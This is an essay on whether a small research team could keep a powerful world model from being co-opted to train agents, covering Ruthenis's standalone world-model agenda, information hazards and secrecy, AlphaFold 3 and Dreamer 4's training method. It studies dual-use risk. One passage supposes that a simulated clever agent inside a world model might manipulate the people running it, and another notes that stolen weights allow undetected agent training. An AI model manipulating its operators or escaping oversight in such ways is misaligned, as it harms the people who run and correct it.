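# Whether a small team can keep a world model from being used to train agents

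## World models, agents and what a team can withhold

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. Engineers train one on recordings of the environment, such as video, sensor logs or players' moves in a game. Given a picture of a cup at the edge of a table and the action "push", the finished model predicts what the next picture will probably look like. It has no goals of its own, such as keeping the cup from breaking.

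Some researchers who worry about AI systems with goals of their own like the idea of a model that only predicts, because it could do useful work, including work on making AI safer, without pursuing anything. But developers also need accurate predictions of what actions lead to in order to build an *agent*, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* for standalone world models therefore includes a plan for privacy. It raised the question of whether a small, careful team can build a powerful world model, use it for safety work, and keep everyone else from making an agent out of it.

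### A room with a heater

Suppose a room has an electric heater, a thermometer and a switch that changes position at most once every ten minutes. Every ten minutes, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off.

A *predictor* takes the present temperature and the position of the switch and returns the next temperature. Given 18 degrees and "on", for example, it returns 19. A *simulator* is a world model that can run forward for many steps, using each output as the next input. Starting from 18 degrees, the sequence on, on, off gives 19, 20, 19, without anyone operating the real heater. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off", and contains no forecast. Connecting that policy to the switch, with the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees, produces an agent, and an ordinary thermostat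 is a very simple example.

For harder tasks the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can write it by hand. Reinforcement learning finds it by trial and error. The designer chooses a *reward*, a number that scores each step: say 1 if the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 if it is not. The learning program starts with a policy that flips the switch at random, records which choices led to more reward, and shifts the policy towards those choices. Formally, it searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

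J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Ten thousand steps of this take 69 days in the real room and perhaps a second in the simulator, where a bad policy can't freeze any real pipes. The designer can also train a different agent without changing the world model. If one line is rewritten so that only temperatures above 30 degrees earn a reward, the same simulator produces an agent that overheats the room.

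### Which sense of "world model"

World models and the agents trained with them were developed together, so a team that wants only the model is trying to separate the two. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the modern term to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a controller with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation generated by such a model.

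The term has since spread. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that covers more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that reinforcement-learning researchers use it to mean learned transition rules, while computer-vision researchers often mean generators of video or 3D scenes. People who build language agents use it for text simulations of websites or social situations. Chu and colleagues propose three levels of world model. A Predictor (level 1) gets single steps right. A Simulator (level 2) chains steps into long runs that are good enough to base decisions on. An Evolver (level 3) designs and runs experiments to revise its own model when its predictions fail.

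Three conditions separate a Simulator from a Predictor, and the heated room illustrates each of them.

- *Long-horizon coherence.* Small errors must not pile up too fast. A predictor that errs by a tenth of a degree per step, always in the same direction, is three degrees off after five hours.
- *Intervention sensitivity.* A different action must change the forecast in the right direction. A model that learned from a room where the heater always ran may forecast that room very well and still return a warm evening for "off".
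- *Constraint consistency.* The run must obey the laws of its domain. An unheated room does not become colder than the air outside.

None of these conditions implies the others, as Chu and colleagues point out.

Level 2 is the relevant sense here, because a level 1 predictor drifts too soon for long training runs and a level 3 system already acts on the world to gather evidence, which the team hoped to avoid. At every level, Chu and colleagues keep the policy and the reward outside the world model. A separate planner uses the model to choose actions that meet an objective, and the same model can serve many planners. Their example is a weather emulator, which can be a full Simulator with no planner attached.

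Other authors define world models differently. In the narrow reinforcement-learning usage that Zidan and colleagues describe, a world model includes a component that predicts reward, so anyone who obtains the model also gets part of the training set-up. Withholding that component helps only a little, since the reward in the heated-room example was one line. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models into renderers, which produce views of a scene; simulators, which model how it behaves; and planners, which choose actions. Under her definition, a system called a world model may itself choose actions.

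Current systems only partly meet the level 2 conditions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, concludes that they fall well short of a rigorous simulator. This matters for agents because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models*. The shortfall gives a careful team little reassurance, because a model too inaccurate for training agents is probably also poor for safety work, and improving it for one purpose tends to improve it for the other.

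### Dual use

A result is *dual use* if it serves both a protective purpose and a harmful one. CounterScene, a system that Chu and colleagues discuss, uses a world model of traffic to search for dangerous driving situations. Over long simulated runs, it produced collisions at a rate of 22.7 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for the strongest rival method. A car maker wants to find those collisions so it can prevent them, but the same search can fabricate hostile scenarios. Chu and colleagues warn that figures in this area come mostly from preprints and are preliminary.

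Two policy papers from July 2026 extend the point to states. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) observe that a model able to steer aid through a disaster zone can guide a weapon through the same terrain. In *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tran (2026) argues that a robust world model could let weaker states develop advanced weapons with far less physical testing. Her forecast concerns models that do not yet exist, and she lists many failures of current ones, such as simulated objects that pass through barriers.

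Her evidence on how easily a predictive model can be adapted to control actions is firmer. Nvidia's Cosmos predicts video, and a variant called Cosmos Policy, produced by further training, outputs motor commands for robots. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from large amounts of video, and 62 hours of robot interaction data were then enough for it to plan how to manipulate unfamiliar objects.

Because single networks now combine rendering, simulation and control, Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that safeguards should attach to the setting in which someone deploys a system rather than to the class of model. For a regulator this is sensible advice. For a small team it is an awkward result, since the setting is the thing it stops controlling once a copy leaves the building. (Li, a co-author of the brief, runs World Labs, a company that builds world models, and the Stanford institute has received money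 from Nvidia and Google. The brief's call for public support of the field deserves a discount for that.)

### Four forms of co-option

*Co-option* means using a finished world model to train agents or to plan, contrary to its makers' intention. It can happen in four ways, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

A thief can copy the model's files, an employee can leave with them, or a customer with legitimate access can use the system for a purpose the team forbade. Most people think of these risks first, and computer security and vetting address them.

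Outsiders can also rediscover the method and build an equivalent. This isn't strictly co-opting the team's work, but it has the same effect, and securing the team's machines doesn't prevent it. A shortage of data may slow outsiders down. Zhang, Wald and colleagues call recordings that pair actions with their results, such as robot trajectories and vehicle fleet logs, the scarcest input, because nobody can scrape them from the web. But the shortage favours large companies with machines already in the field, which a small team is unlikely to have, so it may protect the team from other small teams but from hardly anyone else.

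The team's own organisation can convert the model for training agents. Managers, investors or successors already hold the code and the weights, so they can do this without a leak if they change their minds or replace the people who would object. Any protection against this comes from ownership, charters and funding terms.

Finally, a state can obtain the model by law, by purchase or through its intelligence services. States have a motive to do so. The Stanford brief calls early American leadership in world models an urgent national-security priority, and Tran reports that a 2025 Chinese research roadmap listed building world models as a priority. A commenter on the forum post *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* guessed that very few security and vetting arrangements would keep out a determined government, and it is hard to name a reason why a small team's would. If the guess is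 right, secrecy would leave the material only in the hands of the most capable and dangerous organisations.

### What a team can withhold

*What are information hazards* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted a separate word for information that helps the individual who hears it but does damage if many people know it. He settled on *exfohazard* in a 2022 post, *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*. A method for building powerful world models would be an exfohazard if the worry about agents is right.

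A team has five things it can keep back.

| What the team withholds | How it escapes | What the recipient must still do |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of success | In one sentence, or through published results that only a strong model could explain | Find the method, then do everything below |
| The idea | In a conversation, or because someone else has it too | Write the code, collect data, pay for training |
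| The code | As a small set of text files that anyone with a login can copy in seconds | Collect data, pay for training |
| The weights (the learned parameters) | As very large files, which a thief must get out of the team's machines | Rent computers, then train an agent or attach a planner |
| Access to a running system | Through an account that the team grants or an intruder takes over | Send in actions, collect the predictions, train an agent on them |

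The things that leak most easily, such as ideas, leave the recipient with the most work. A rival may need years of work to use a leaked idea, but needs a few weeks or less to use stolen weights. The size of the weights gives some protection because an unusual transfer can set off an alarm, but the protection is limited. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under half an hour.

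Access is the only thing a team can take back, and it can do so only partly. Wang and colleagues distinguish planning with a model, where the planner uses it for every decision, from learning in imagination, where a policy learns from simulated runs and may never need the model again. (The section on Dreamer 4 goes through the steps.) If the team closes an account, a planner that depended on it stops working, but a policy that has already learned from the model does not.

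Ideas are the hardest thing for a team to withhold. In *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* (2023), Ruthenis proposed that a person who learns of a dangerous idea only from other alignment researchers should not pass it on, but that a person who already knew it, or whose own research later leads to it, may speak freely. Under this rule, telling someone an idea does not make that person more likely to spread it. The rule relies on people judging honestly where their ideas came from, which is not easy after a year of working near the person who told them. It also does not cover ideas that people discover independently.

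### The head-start test

A precaution need not hold for ever. It has to hold for longer than the protective use of the model takes. Let P be the time the team needs for its safety work once the model is complete. Let H be the *head start*, the time between completion of the model and the first use of it, or of an equivalent, for agents outside the team's control. The precautions succeed if H > P. Any one form of co-option ends the head start, so

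H = min(H_copying, H_rediscovery, H_own organisation, H_state).

Excellent locks therefore buy nothing beyond the date on which a rival would have built the thing anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety work takes two years after the model is finished, and that a competent rival who hears the central idea needs three years to build an equivalent and put it to use. If the idea gets out on the day the team finishes the model, the team has a three-year head start, a year more than it needs. But if a team member described the idea at a workshop eighteen months before then, the head start is only eighteen months, six months too short, even though nobody stole any files. Precautions therefore matter from the first promising result, well before there is a model to guard.

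P is the harder quantity to estimate because safety research has no set completion date. If the research needs outside reviewers or collaborators, they will learn some of what the team wanted to withhold. The team may also not learn that its head start has ended, since a rival with a working agent has its own reasons to keep it secret.

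## The Standalone World-Models agenda and its plan for privacy

Between 22 and 26 September 2025, Ruthenis, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, posted his agenda and four follow-ups on the forum LessWrong. He thinks there are too few competent people and too little time to work out how to make a superhuman agent pursue what its makers intend. He therefore proposes building a world model strong enough to get people out of the danger without their having to deal with agents at all.

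*Research Agenda* requires such a model to contain, or be able to generate, enough knowledge to solve the problem of dangerous AI. Ruthenis's examples are a full method for reading the inner workings of neural networks, technology for copying a human mind into a computer, ways to make adults more intelligent, and a direct solution to alignment. The model must also be safe, so no agent may sit on top of it or emerge inside it. People must be able to read it in a symbolic language, with effort he compares to understanding a vast codebase and learning new physics from a textbook. He hoped to build it in three to five years and thought less than a decade was realistic.

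P, the time needed for the safety work, would differ greatly between these products. A proof about alignment might be usable within weeks. A treatment that makes adults more intelligent would need human trials, and the people treated would then need years to do the research that others had failed to do. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, asked in the comments which decisive act the model would be used for. Ruthenis answered another of his points publicly and moved the rest of the discussion to e-mail, so there is no public estimate of P.

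### From compression to a readable model

The agenda's technical bet is that a program which compresses varied data hard enough will produce a world model as a by-product. The heated room shows why. Suppose someone logs 10,000 temperatures at one byte each, which makes a file of 10,000 bytes. A compressor that discovers the rule "up one degree if the heater is on, down one if it is off" can store the rule as a program of perhaps 100 bytes, plus one bit for each switch position, about 1,350 bytes in all. The standard way to write the quantity it minimises is

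L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data D. The shortest file contains the rule because the rule is what the readings have in common.

Ruthenis expects the same to hold at every scale. He relies on a claim from the natural abstractions research programme that the parts of a system are independent given its high-level state. Four thermometers in the corners of the room rise and fall together, but their errors relative to the room's temperature are unrelated. A good compressor stores the shared temperature once and the four errors separately. Repeating this over cells, organs, people and economies should give a hierarchy in which no fact appears twice and a reader can find any part by working down from the top.

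A short file may still be unreadable, as the weights of a neural network are. Ruthenis therefore proposes measuring length in a language people understand, such as Python. A network with 100 billion parameters then counts as 100 billion separate numbers, which makes it a very long way to define anything. If the compressor needs concepts that humans lack, the shortest way to introduce them should be a chain of small definitions, each simple given the ones before. A commenter objected that some short Python programs are very hard to understand, and that the shorter version of a program is sometimes the harder one. Ruthenis conceded that his hope rests partly on the universe not requiring such programs, which nobody can check in advance.

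He divides the work into three subproblems. *Abstraction-learning* is the problem of finding a high-level variable given the low-level variables that make it up. He thinks the solution involves splitting their information into parts that only one variable carries, parts that several share, and parts that appear only in combination, as when two switches control one lamp and you need to know the positions of both to tell whether it is lit. He considers the theory well developed. He calls the problem of recognising a known structure in a new place *truesight*. Fixed links between words and things can't solve it because the text on a newspaper's front page, for example, refers to different events each day. He claims a solid understanding of this problem but has not yet formalised it.

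*Dataset-assembly* has to resolve a circular dependency between those two. Learning abstractions requires many samples of the same structure, but recognising the same structure requires knowing the abstractions. The program must therefore find useful ways to slice raw data by itself. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis wrote that he had not yet done much work on this third subproblem, so he had the least to keep secret about it. The schedule also depends on it most heavily.

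### The exchange in the comments

Privacy came up in the comments below the post. A commenter who liked the idea described it as training the world's most powerful autoencoder, a system that compresses data and then restores it, with the extra requirement that people can read the compressed form. But the commenter also pointed out that the agenda needs an advance in learning to predict, which someone might combine with model-based reinforcement learning, where a policy learns or plans with the help of a world model.

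The warning is well supported. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls the recipe for superhuman agents "no longer a mystery": given a capable network and a simulator or another source of fast feedback, reinforcement learning can train an agent to a high level. Its examples come from Go, mathematics and competitive programming, where feedback is easy to get. A general world model would make it easy to get in more fields.

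Ruthenis agreed. Detailed sketches of sufficiently powerful compression algorithms are dual use, he replied, and nobody should publish them openly.

The commenter asked what precautions he would take, since developers had "basically instantly" turned the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to reinforcement learning and agents. Unless Ruthenis worked alone and had a very strong will, would the same not be the natural path for any company or group with a finished simulator? ("Instantly" is too strong, as the history of GPT-2 will make clear, but the direction is right.)

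Ruthenis proposed sharing the dangerous material only with specific people who understand the risk from advanced AI, can avoid discussing the material in public, and would contribute something useful. He added that groups manage to keep commercial secrets, and that this is a similar task with somewhat higher stakes.

The commenter replied that AI researchers are notoriously bad at this, and that the people who run OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said much the same when their organisations were starting out. Ruthenis answered that he was "painfully aware of all the skulls lying around", and the discussion of precautions ended there.

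His answer addresses leaks. The commenter had also asked about the group itself, which could convert the model without leaking anything, and on that point Ruthenis offered only the character of the people he would choose. For the plan to work, all of the following have to be true:

- The dangerous part of the research can be kept apart from the part that Ruthenis publishes.
- He can pick people who stay silent and do not later decide to build an agent.
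- A group can keep this secret in the way that companies keep theirs.
- The secret survives the move from theory to engineering.
- Nobody outside the group reaches an equivalent too soon.

### Drawing the line between public and private

Ruthenis has published the agenda's goal, its argument from compression, its subproblems and the progress on each. He withholds specific ideas about compression algorithms, which he treats as exfohazards, and in a footnote he asks people to send such ideas by private message. He offered bounties of $5 to $100, from a pool of $500, for criticism and useful information.

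He kept to this in the thread. A researcher in program induction, which develops ways to infer programs from data, called the plan "a distant point on a nearly blank map" and doubted that Ruthenis had any advantage over people who had proposed hierarchical representations for decades. Ruthenis began to consider how to list his reasons, decided against doing so in public, and promised a private answer. He asked the researcher to post an impression afterwards, so that others would have some evidence of how convincing the reasons were. This is a sensible compromise, similar to confidential peer review, but everyone else still has to rely on one reader's verdict.

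Ruthenis's later roadmap makes it doubtful that he drew the line in the right place. He described it on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, in an undated update that was online by May 2026. It has five steps: specify mathematically what a well-structured world model is, derive an algorithm that extracts one from data, prove the algorithm safe, find a version that runs on real computers, and write the code. He calls the first step probably the hardest and expects the second to be fairly straightforward once the first is complete. If he is right, the specification is nearly as sensitive as the algorithm, because a competent mathematician could get from one to the other. But his follow-up posts discuss the theory behind the specification most freely, and other researchers on natural abstractions work on it too, so a policy that guards only algorithms may start one step too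 late.

### Choosing the people

Ruthenis's three criteria concern understanding, discretion and usefulness. A person can meet all three and still favour building an agent three years later, even while understanding the risk, perhaps because a rival is close and an agent built by careful people looks like the lesser evil. The commenter is guessing at what the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would have said, but correctly identifies this kind of failure.

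Byrnes usually begs people not to reverse-engineer the human neocortex, and he thought that Ruthenis's project, if it succeeded, would end up somewhere similar. He would grudgingly accept such work from someone who was very worried about AI, kept the results secret unless there was a very strong case that sharing them would help, and in fact had good judgement on that question. When Ruthenis thanked him for the vote of confidence, Byrnes pointed out that his statement was conditional and that he had not said whether Ruthenis met the condition. He added that he hoped his own judgement was good but found it hard to know, a difficulty that a small team also faces with every recruit.

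Donors also have a say. Thomas Larsen gave the project $40,000 through Manifund, the amount Ruthenis says he needs to live on for a year. At that scale, no investor can demand a product. But a different donor, in a cautious endorsement on Manifund, hoped that planned empirical work would yield "legible and exciting results" and attract more attention. That hope is reasonable for someone funding research, but it is in tension with the plan to keep the most exciting results private.

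### How far the comparison with commercial secrets holds

Companies keep secrets, some for decades. The comparison supports Ruthenis to the extent that it shows ordinary people with ordinary contracts keeping valuable methods secret.

But a company guards a method so that it alone can use it, and it pays its employees out of the profits. The group Ruthenis has in mind must keep others from using the model to train agents and also refrain from doing so itself, while the possible gains grow. A closer comparison would be a firm that invents a profitable process, shelves it, and keeps the staff who know how to run it.

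Companies can also rely on the law, which would hardly help here. A court can order a thief to stop using a trade secret and to pay damages. It generally cannot stop a rival who discovered the same thing independently, and damages would not undo the kind of harm Ruthenis fears. Many commercial secrets also need to last only until the next product, and firms survive when those secrets leak. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how often a group can keep a secret when the first leak would end the project. MIRI, a research institute that made privacy its default, is a closer precedent than any company, and a later section covers it.

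### From a small group to an engineering effort

Under the plan in *Research Agenda*, a small group of researchers would do the theory, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort to put it into practice. All of Ruthenis's criteria are harder to apply in the second phase. Ten theorists may all know each other, but a project that rents large amounts of computing power also has engineers, administrators, suppliers and funders, many of whom join for the work or the pay. Ruthenis has written that he could usefully spend up to a million dollars a year, 25 times his present budget, on ten mathematicians and engineers just to explore unlikely leads.

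As of the 2026 update, Ruthenis now expects large language models to write the code almost instantly, and hopes that models with superhuman mathematical ability will do much of the derivation before that. This could remove the need for most of the engineering team, which is the most obvious source of leaks.

Using a language model as an assistant creates two other problems. First, if the group uses a commercial model, it sends the algorithm to an AI company, the kind of organisation it most wants to keep the algorithm from. The group can avoid this by running an open-weights model on its own machines, but that assistant will be weaker. Second, outsiders have similar tools. If a language model turns a leaked idea into working code in days, the rival in the earlier example no longer needs three years, only the time it takes to get data and computing power.

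If Ruthenis's other hopes are borne out, they would also shorten the time it takes to turn a leaked idea into a working copy. He argues that the human brain builds its world model with a reasonable amount of compute, perhaps shockingly little, so an efficient algorithm should exist. His example of training data is the Pile, a large collection of text that anyone can obtain. The finished model should also be as short as the data allows, which would make it easier to smuggle out than the weights of an ordinary network with the same knowledge.

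Ruthenis also warns that the fourth step might need an insight as large as deep learning itself, of a kind he would not know how to look for. He thinks the search would be an undertaking for all of humanity, even with help from language models. It would then be too large for a small group and could not be kept private.

### Rivals who take another route

*Research Agenda* notes that almost nobody works on this problem with modern tools. This makes a long head start over people who copy the method more likely, but a company can also end that head start by building an opaque world model through ordinary scaling, if the model is accurate enough to train agents.

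One commenter thought this would happen long before the agenda paid off, and guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that an interpretable world model extracted from a hypothetical GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Another argued that computing power grows exponentially while the supply of researchers barely grows, so methods that need much human thought lose to methods that need only more computers. Ruthenis replied that translating a model into a readable language adds a roughly fixed overhead and that everything before the final reading would be automatic. That addresses the work of running the algorithm, but inventing it still takes years of human work, and rivals keep scaling during those years. He now gives a 50 per cent chance that he will have the theory within 2027 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2028, and says no outside measure exists to check these estimates.

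Even if rivals get opaque models first, a readable one would be worth stealing because it makes agents easier to direct. Someone who wants an agent to pursue a goal in a black-box model must find a way to recognise that goal in pixels or activations, whereas in a readable model the goal may be a named variable and the reward can be written in one line, as in the heated-room example. Ruthenis made a similar point in an earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, arguing that people who can read an AI's world model could make the AI interpret commands as they meant them. That would align the AI to whoever gives the orders, which he called potentially dangerous.

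### Leaving agents out of the data

Ruthenis also proposes limiting what the model knows, though in response to a different worry. A commenter argued that a world model has to model the agents who shape the world, and that a good enough simulation of a clever agent might try to manipulate the people running it. Ruthenis replied that the simplest defence is to train on data without agents. A model of biology and physics might be enough to develop medical treatments or mind uploading, and a model of mathematics might be enough to prove theorems about alignment.

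The heated room shows how agents enter the data. Suppose a thermostat controlled the heater during the logging. The shortest file then stores the thermostat's rule, "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off", instead of the 10,000 switch positions, because the whole record follows from the rule. This saves about 1,200 bytes, so the compressor learns a policy even if no one intended it to.

The commenter accepted that physics and biology are less worrying than human affairs, but doubted that anyone could remove the traces of agents from the data, since biology contains agents and people chose which measurements to record. Removing every trace might also make the model extremely unreliable. Ruthenis had considered mixing in synthetic data to hide such traces, and thought this might be feasible for mathematics but probably not for physics or biology. He also saw a risk in the mathematical case, since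 reasoning about theorems on agents may require imagining agents.

The restriction still limits co-option after a model is stolen, whereas secrecy does not. An outsider who steals a model of protein chemistry cannot use it to train an agent to run a company or break into computers, because the model contains neither companies nor computers. But the restriction is in the data, not the algorithm, so anyone who has the algorithm can immediately run it on the Pile.

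### AlphaFold 3 as a test

AlphaFold 3, made by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, is a good test case because it is a powerful predictor in a narrow field and its makers at first held it back. Given the chemical make-up of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules, it predicts the three-dimensional structure they form together. It does not predict how a system changes over time in response to a series of actions, so it is not a Simulator as Chu and colleagues define the term.

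Abramson and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Scientists could query it on a free web server, for non-commercial purposes and up to a daily limit. Hundreds of them protested in an open letter that they could not check or build on the work. Google DeepMind promised the code within six months and released it in November 2024, with the weights available to academics on request.

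By then others had rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. In November, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 under a licence that allows commercial use. Withholding the code thus gave AlphaFold 3's makers a lead of three to six months. That is far less than the three years in the invented example, but exclusivity was harder to keep than in the case Ruthenis plans for, because the *Nature* paper had described the method in detail and most of the training data came from a public archive of protein structures. The makers also weren't trying to prevent all use, since they held the code back partly for the sake of Isomorphic's drug business.

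Turning a structure predictor into a design tool took little extra work. BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses AlphaFold 2, the openly available predecessor of AlphaFold 3. The program starts with a random protein sequence and a target the protein should bind to. AlphaFold 2 predicts how the two fit together, a score rates the result, and the program traces the score back through the network to find which changes to the sequence would raise it. After many rounds, it produces a candidate to test in the laboratory. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the target. In April 2025, Cho and colleagues reported BoltzDesign1, which applies the same method to Boltz-1, an open equivalent of AlphaFold 3. This required neither Google DeepMind's permission nor its files, and came eleven months after the announcement of AlphaFold 3.

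None of this was strictly co-option, since the makers of these predictors welcomed protein design. But it shows that a model that only predicts can be used for design once someone adds a score and a search. The narrow domain did limit the results to proteins, and no one got a general-purpose agent from the search. For a team that fears agents acting in human society, losing control of a biology model is much less dangerous than losing control of a model of everything. Restricting the model to biology gives far less protection against new toxins.

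### Whether the model needs an agent to build it

Byrnes had a more basic objection, that a good world model cannot be built without agency. There are endless things one could learn. A researcher interested in wrinkled shirts could discover theorems in the patterns of wrinkles or study whether a sheep's diet affects its wool, and possible inventions add still more choices. Something has to decide what is worth learning, and Byrnes thinks only an agent that wants something can do that, because what it wants makes some information more valuable than the rest.

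Ruthenis replied that the makers can choose the data so that the program studies only what they need. Ruthenis also argued that a model doesn't have to contain every invention in advance, just as a person doesn't store the idea of a triangular light bulb before someone mentions one. The model can store the parts and combine them on request. If combining them requires agency, a human operator who understands the model can supply it.

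AlphaFold 3 supports Ruthenis's view for narrow domains, since people chose the data and no agent explored anything. For broader models, practice is moving towards Byrnes's view. In *PROWL*, Cameron (2026) announced a system in which reinforcement-learning agents search games and simulators for situations where a world model fails, so that the model can improve on them. The announcement comes from the developer and gives no measured gain, and the method could be useful without being necessary. But a team that adopted it would train agents before finishing its world model.

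Ruthenis's second reply creates a problem for the privacy plan even if it is correct. An operator who picks a goal, asks the model what would follow from various actions and chooses among them is doing what a policy does, only more slowly. A program can replace the operator, and a commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* predicts that someone will always make that replacement. The commenter agrees that leaving capable models as predictors would be far safer, but says that turning one into an agent can be as easy as prompting it to keep pursuing a goal with the tools provided, and that people want a system that does their work for them. Ruthenis wants a mathematical guarantee that his algorithm turns data into a world model and does "absolutely nothing else". That guarantee would cover the algorithm but not who or what queries the finished model.

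## Dreamer 4: how a finished world model is used to train an agent

Engineers have already published a method for turning a predictor into an agent. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a series of better pickaxes, smelt iron and dig. This takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 practised inside a simulator learned from recordings of people playing, and never interacted with the game itself during training.

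### The three phases

In the first phase, the engineers train only a world model, with no task or reward. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each video frame into a compact set of numbers, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and the player's actions. If a recording comes without actions, a placeholder stands in for them. A person can play inside the resulting simulator with a mouse and keyboard. Out of 16 tests, such as building a wall or riding a boat, a human player could complete 14 inside Dreamer 4's model and 5 inside the best rival model.

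In the second phase, the engineers add inputs called agent tokens, which specify which of 20 tasks the network should perform, such as mining iron ore. They also add two small output modules, or heads. The policy head learns to imitate the human players by predicting the actions they took when they accomplished the task. The reward head learns to predict when the task is complete, using event records that came with the recordings. The whole network also keeps training on video prediction so that it doesn't lose that skill.

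Information flows from the rest of the network to the agent tokens, but not back. Without this restriction, the model might learn that a diamond tends to appear whenever the task is "mine a diamond", whatever the player does, and the agent would then learn nothing from practising in it. The restriction also means that someone can remove the agent tokens from the finished system without changing its forecasts.

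The third phase is reinforcement learning in imagination. The program starts from a moment in a recording. The policy head picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next frame, the reward head scores it, and the cycle repeats. A new value head estimates how much reward is still to come. The program uses these imagined runs to improve the policy and value heads and leaves the rest of the network frozen. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole network in this phase helped slightly more but took more compute.

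### What the policy maximises

For each imagined step t, the program first computes a return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the reward that the reward head predicts, and vₜ is the value head's estimate of the rewards to come. The factor cₜ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it has ended. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the imagined rewards of later steps get relative to the value head's estimate. At the last imagined step, R equals that estimate, which accounts for the rewards beyond the end of the run. Hafner and colleagues set the discount γ at 0.997, so a reward 231 steps ahead, or about 11.5 seconds of play, counts half as much as an immediate one.

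The difference Aₜ = Rₜ − vₜ, called the advantage, shows whether a run went better than the value head expected. The program puts the imagined states with an advantage of zero or more into a set D⁺ and the others into a set D⁻. The policy then maximises

α · mean over D⁺ of ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ) − (1 − α) · mean over D⁻ of ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ) − β · mean over all states of KL[π(· | sᵢ) ‖ π_prior(· | sᵢ)].

Hafner and colleagues write this as a loss to minimise, with the signs reversed. The term π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives action aᵢ in imagined state sᵢ. The first part makes actions that turned out well more likely, and the second makes actions that turned out badly less likely. With α at 0.5, the two count equally. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitation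 policy from the second phase. With β at 0.3, the last part keeps the agent fairly close to human play.

Suppose the value head predicts a return of 5 when the heated room is at 18 degrees. An imagined run that starts with "on" returns 7, and one that starts with "off" returns 4. The program makes "on" more likely at 18 degrees and "off" less likely. It uses only the sign of the advantage, so a task with large rewards doesn't have more influence on training than one with small rewards.

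Every quantity in this objective comes from the network's predictions, except the starting points, which come from recordings. An outsider who has the weights and some recordings can therefore train an agent without access to the real environment, and nobody watching that environment would notice the training.

### What the agent achieved

The recordings came from VPT, an earlier OpenAI project that paid contractors to play Minecraft. They contain 2,541 hours of video with the matching mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, in random worlds it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item.

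| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 98.5 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model plus imitation | 99.6 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT, OpenAI's agent, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, with actions that another network had predicted. Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model for images and text, to imitate the players. The fourth row shows Dreamer 4 after its second phase.

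Dreamer 4 became known for obtaining diamonds, which it did in seven of 1,000 episodes. The iron pickaxe result is better evidence, because practice in imagination raised the success rate from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, a difference much too large to be due to chance over 1,000 episodes.

The step before it produced an even larger gain. An agent trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 per cent of episodes, while one whose imitation training started from the world model did so in 16.9 per cent. Part of this gain may come from the extra recordings used to train the world model, but Hafner and colleagues conclude that learning to predict video also helps a network choose actions. So a world model's weights are useful to someone building an agent even if they never run the model as a simulator.

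In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of how closely predicted frames match real ones, the model achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that a full set of action labels brings. With 10 hours of actions, it achieved 53 and 75 per cent. These figures describe only the world model, and the agent in the table had the actions for the whole dataset. They still suggest that a world model learns mostly from video alone and needs much less data to learn what the actions do.

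### Planning without training a policy

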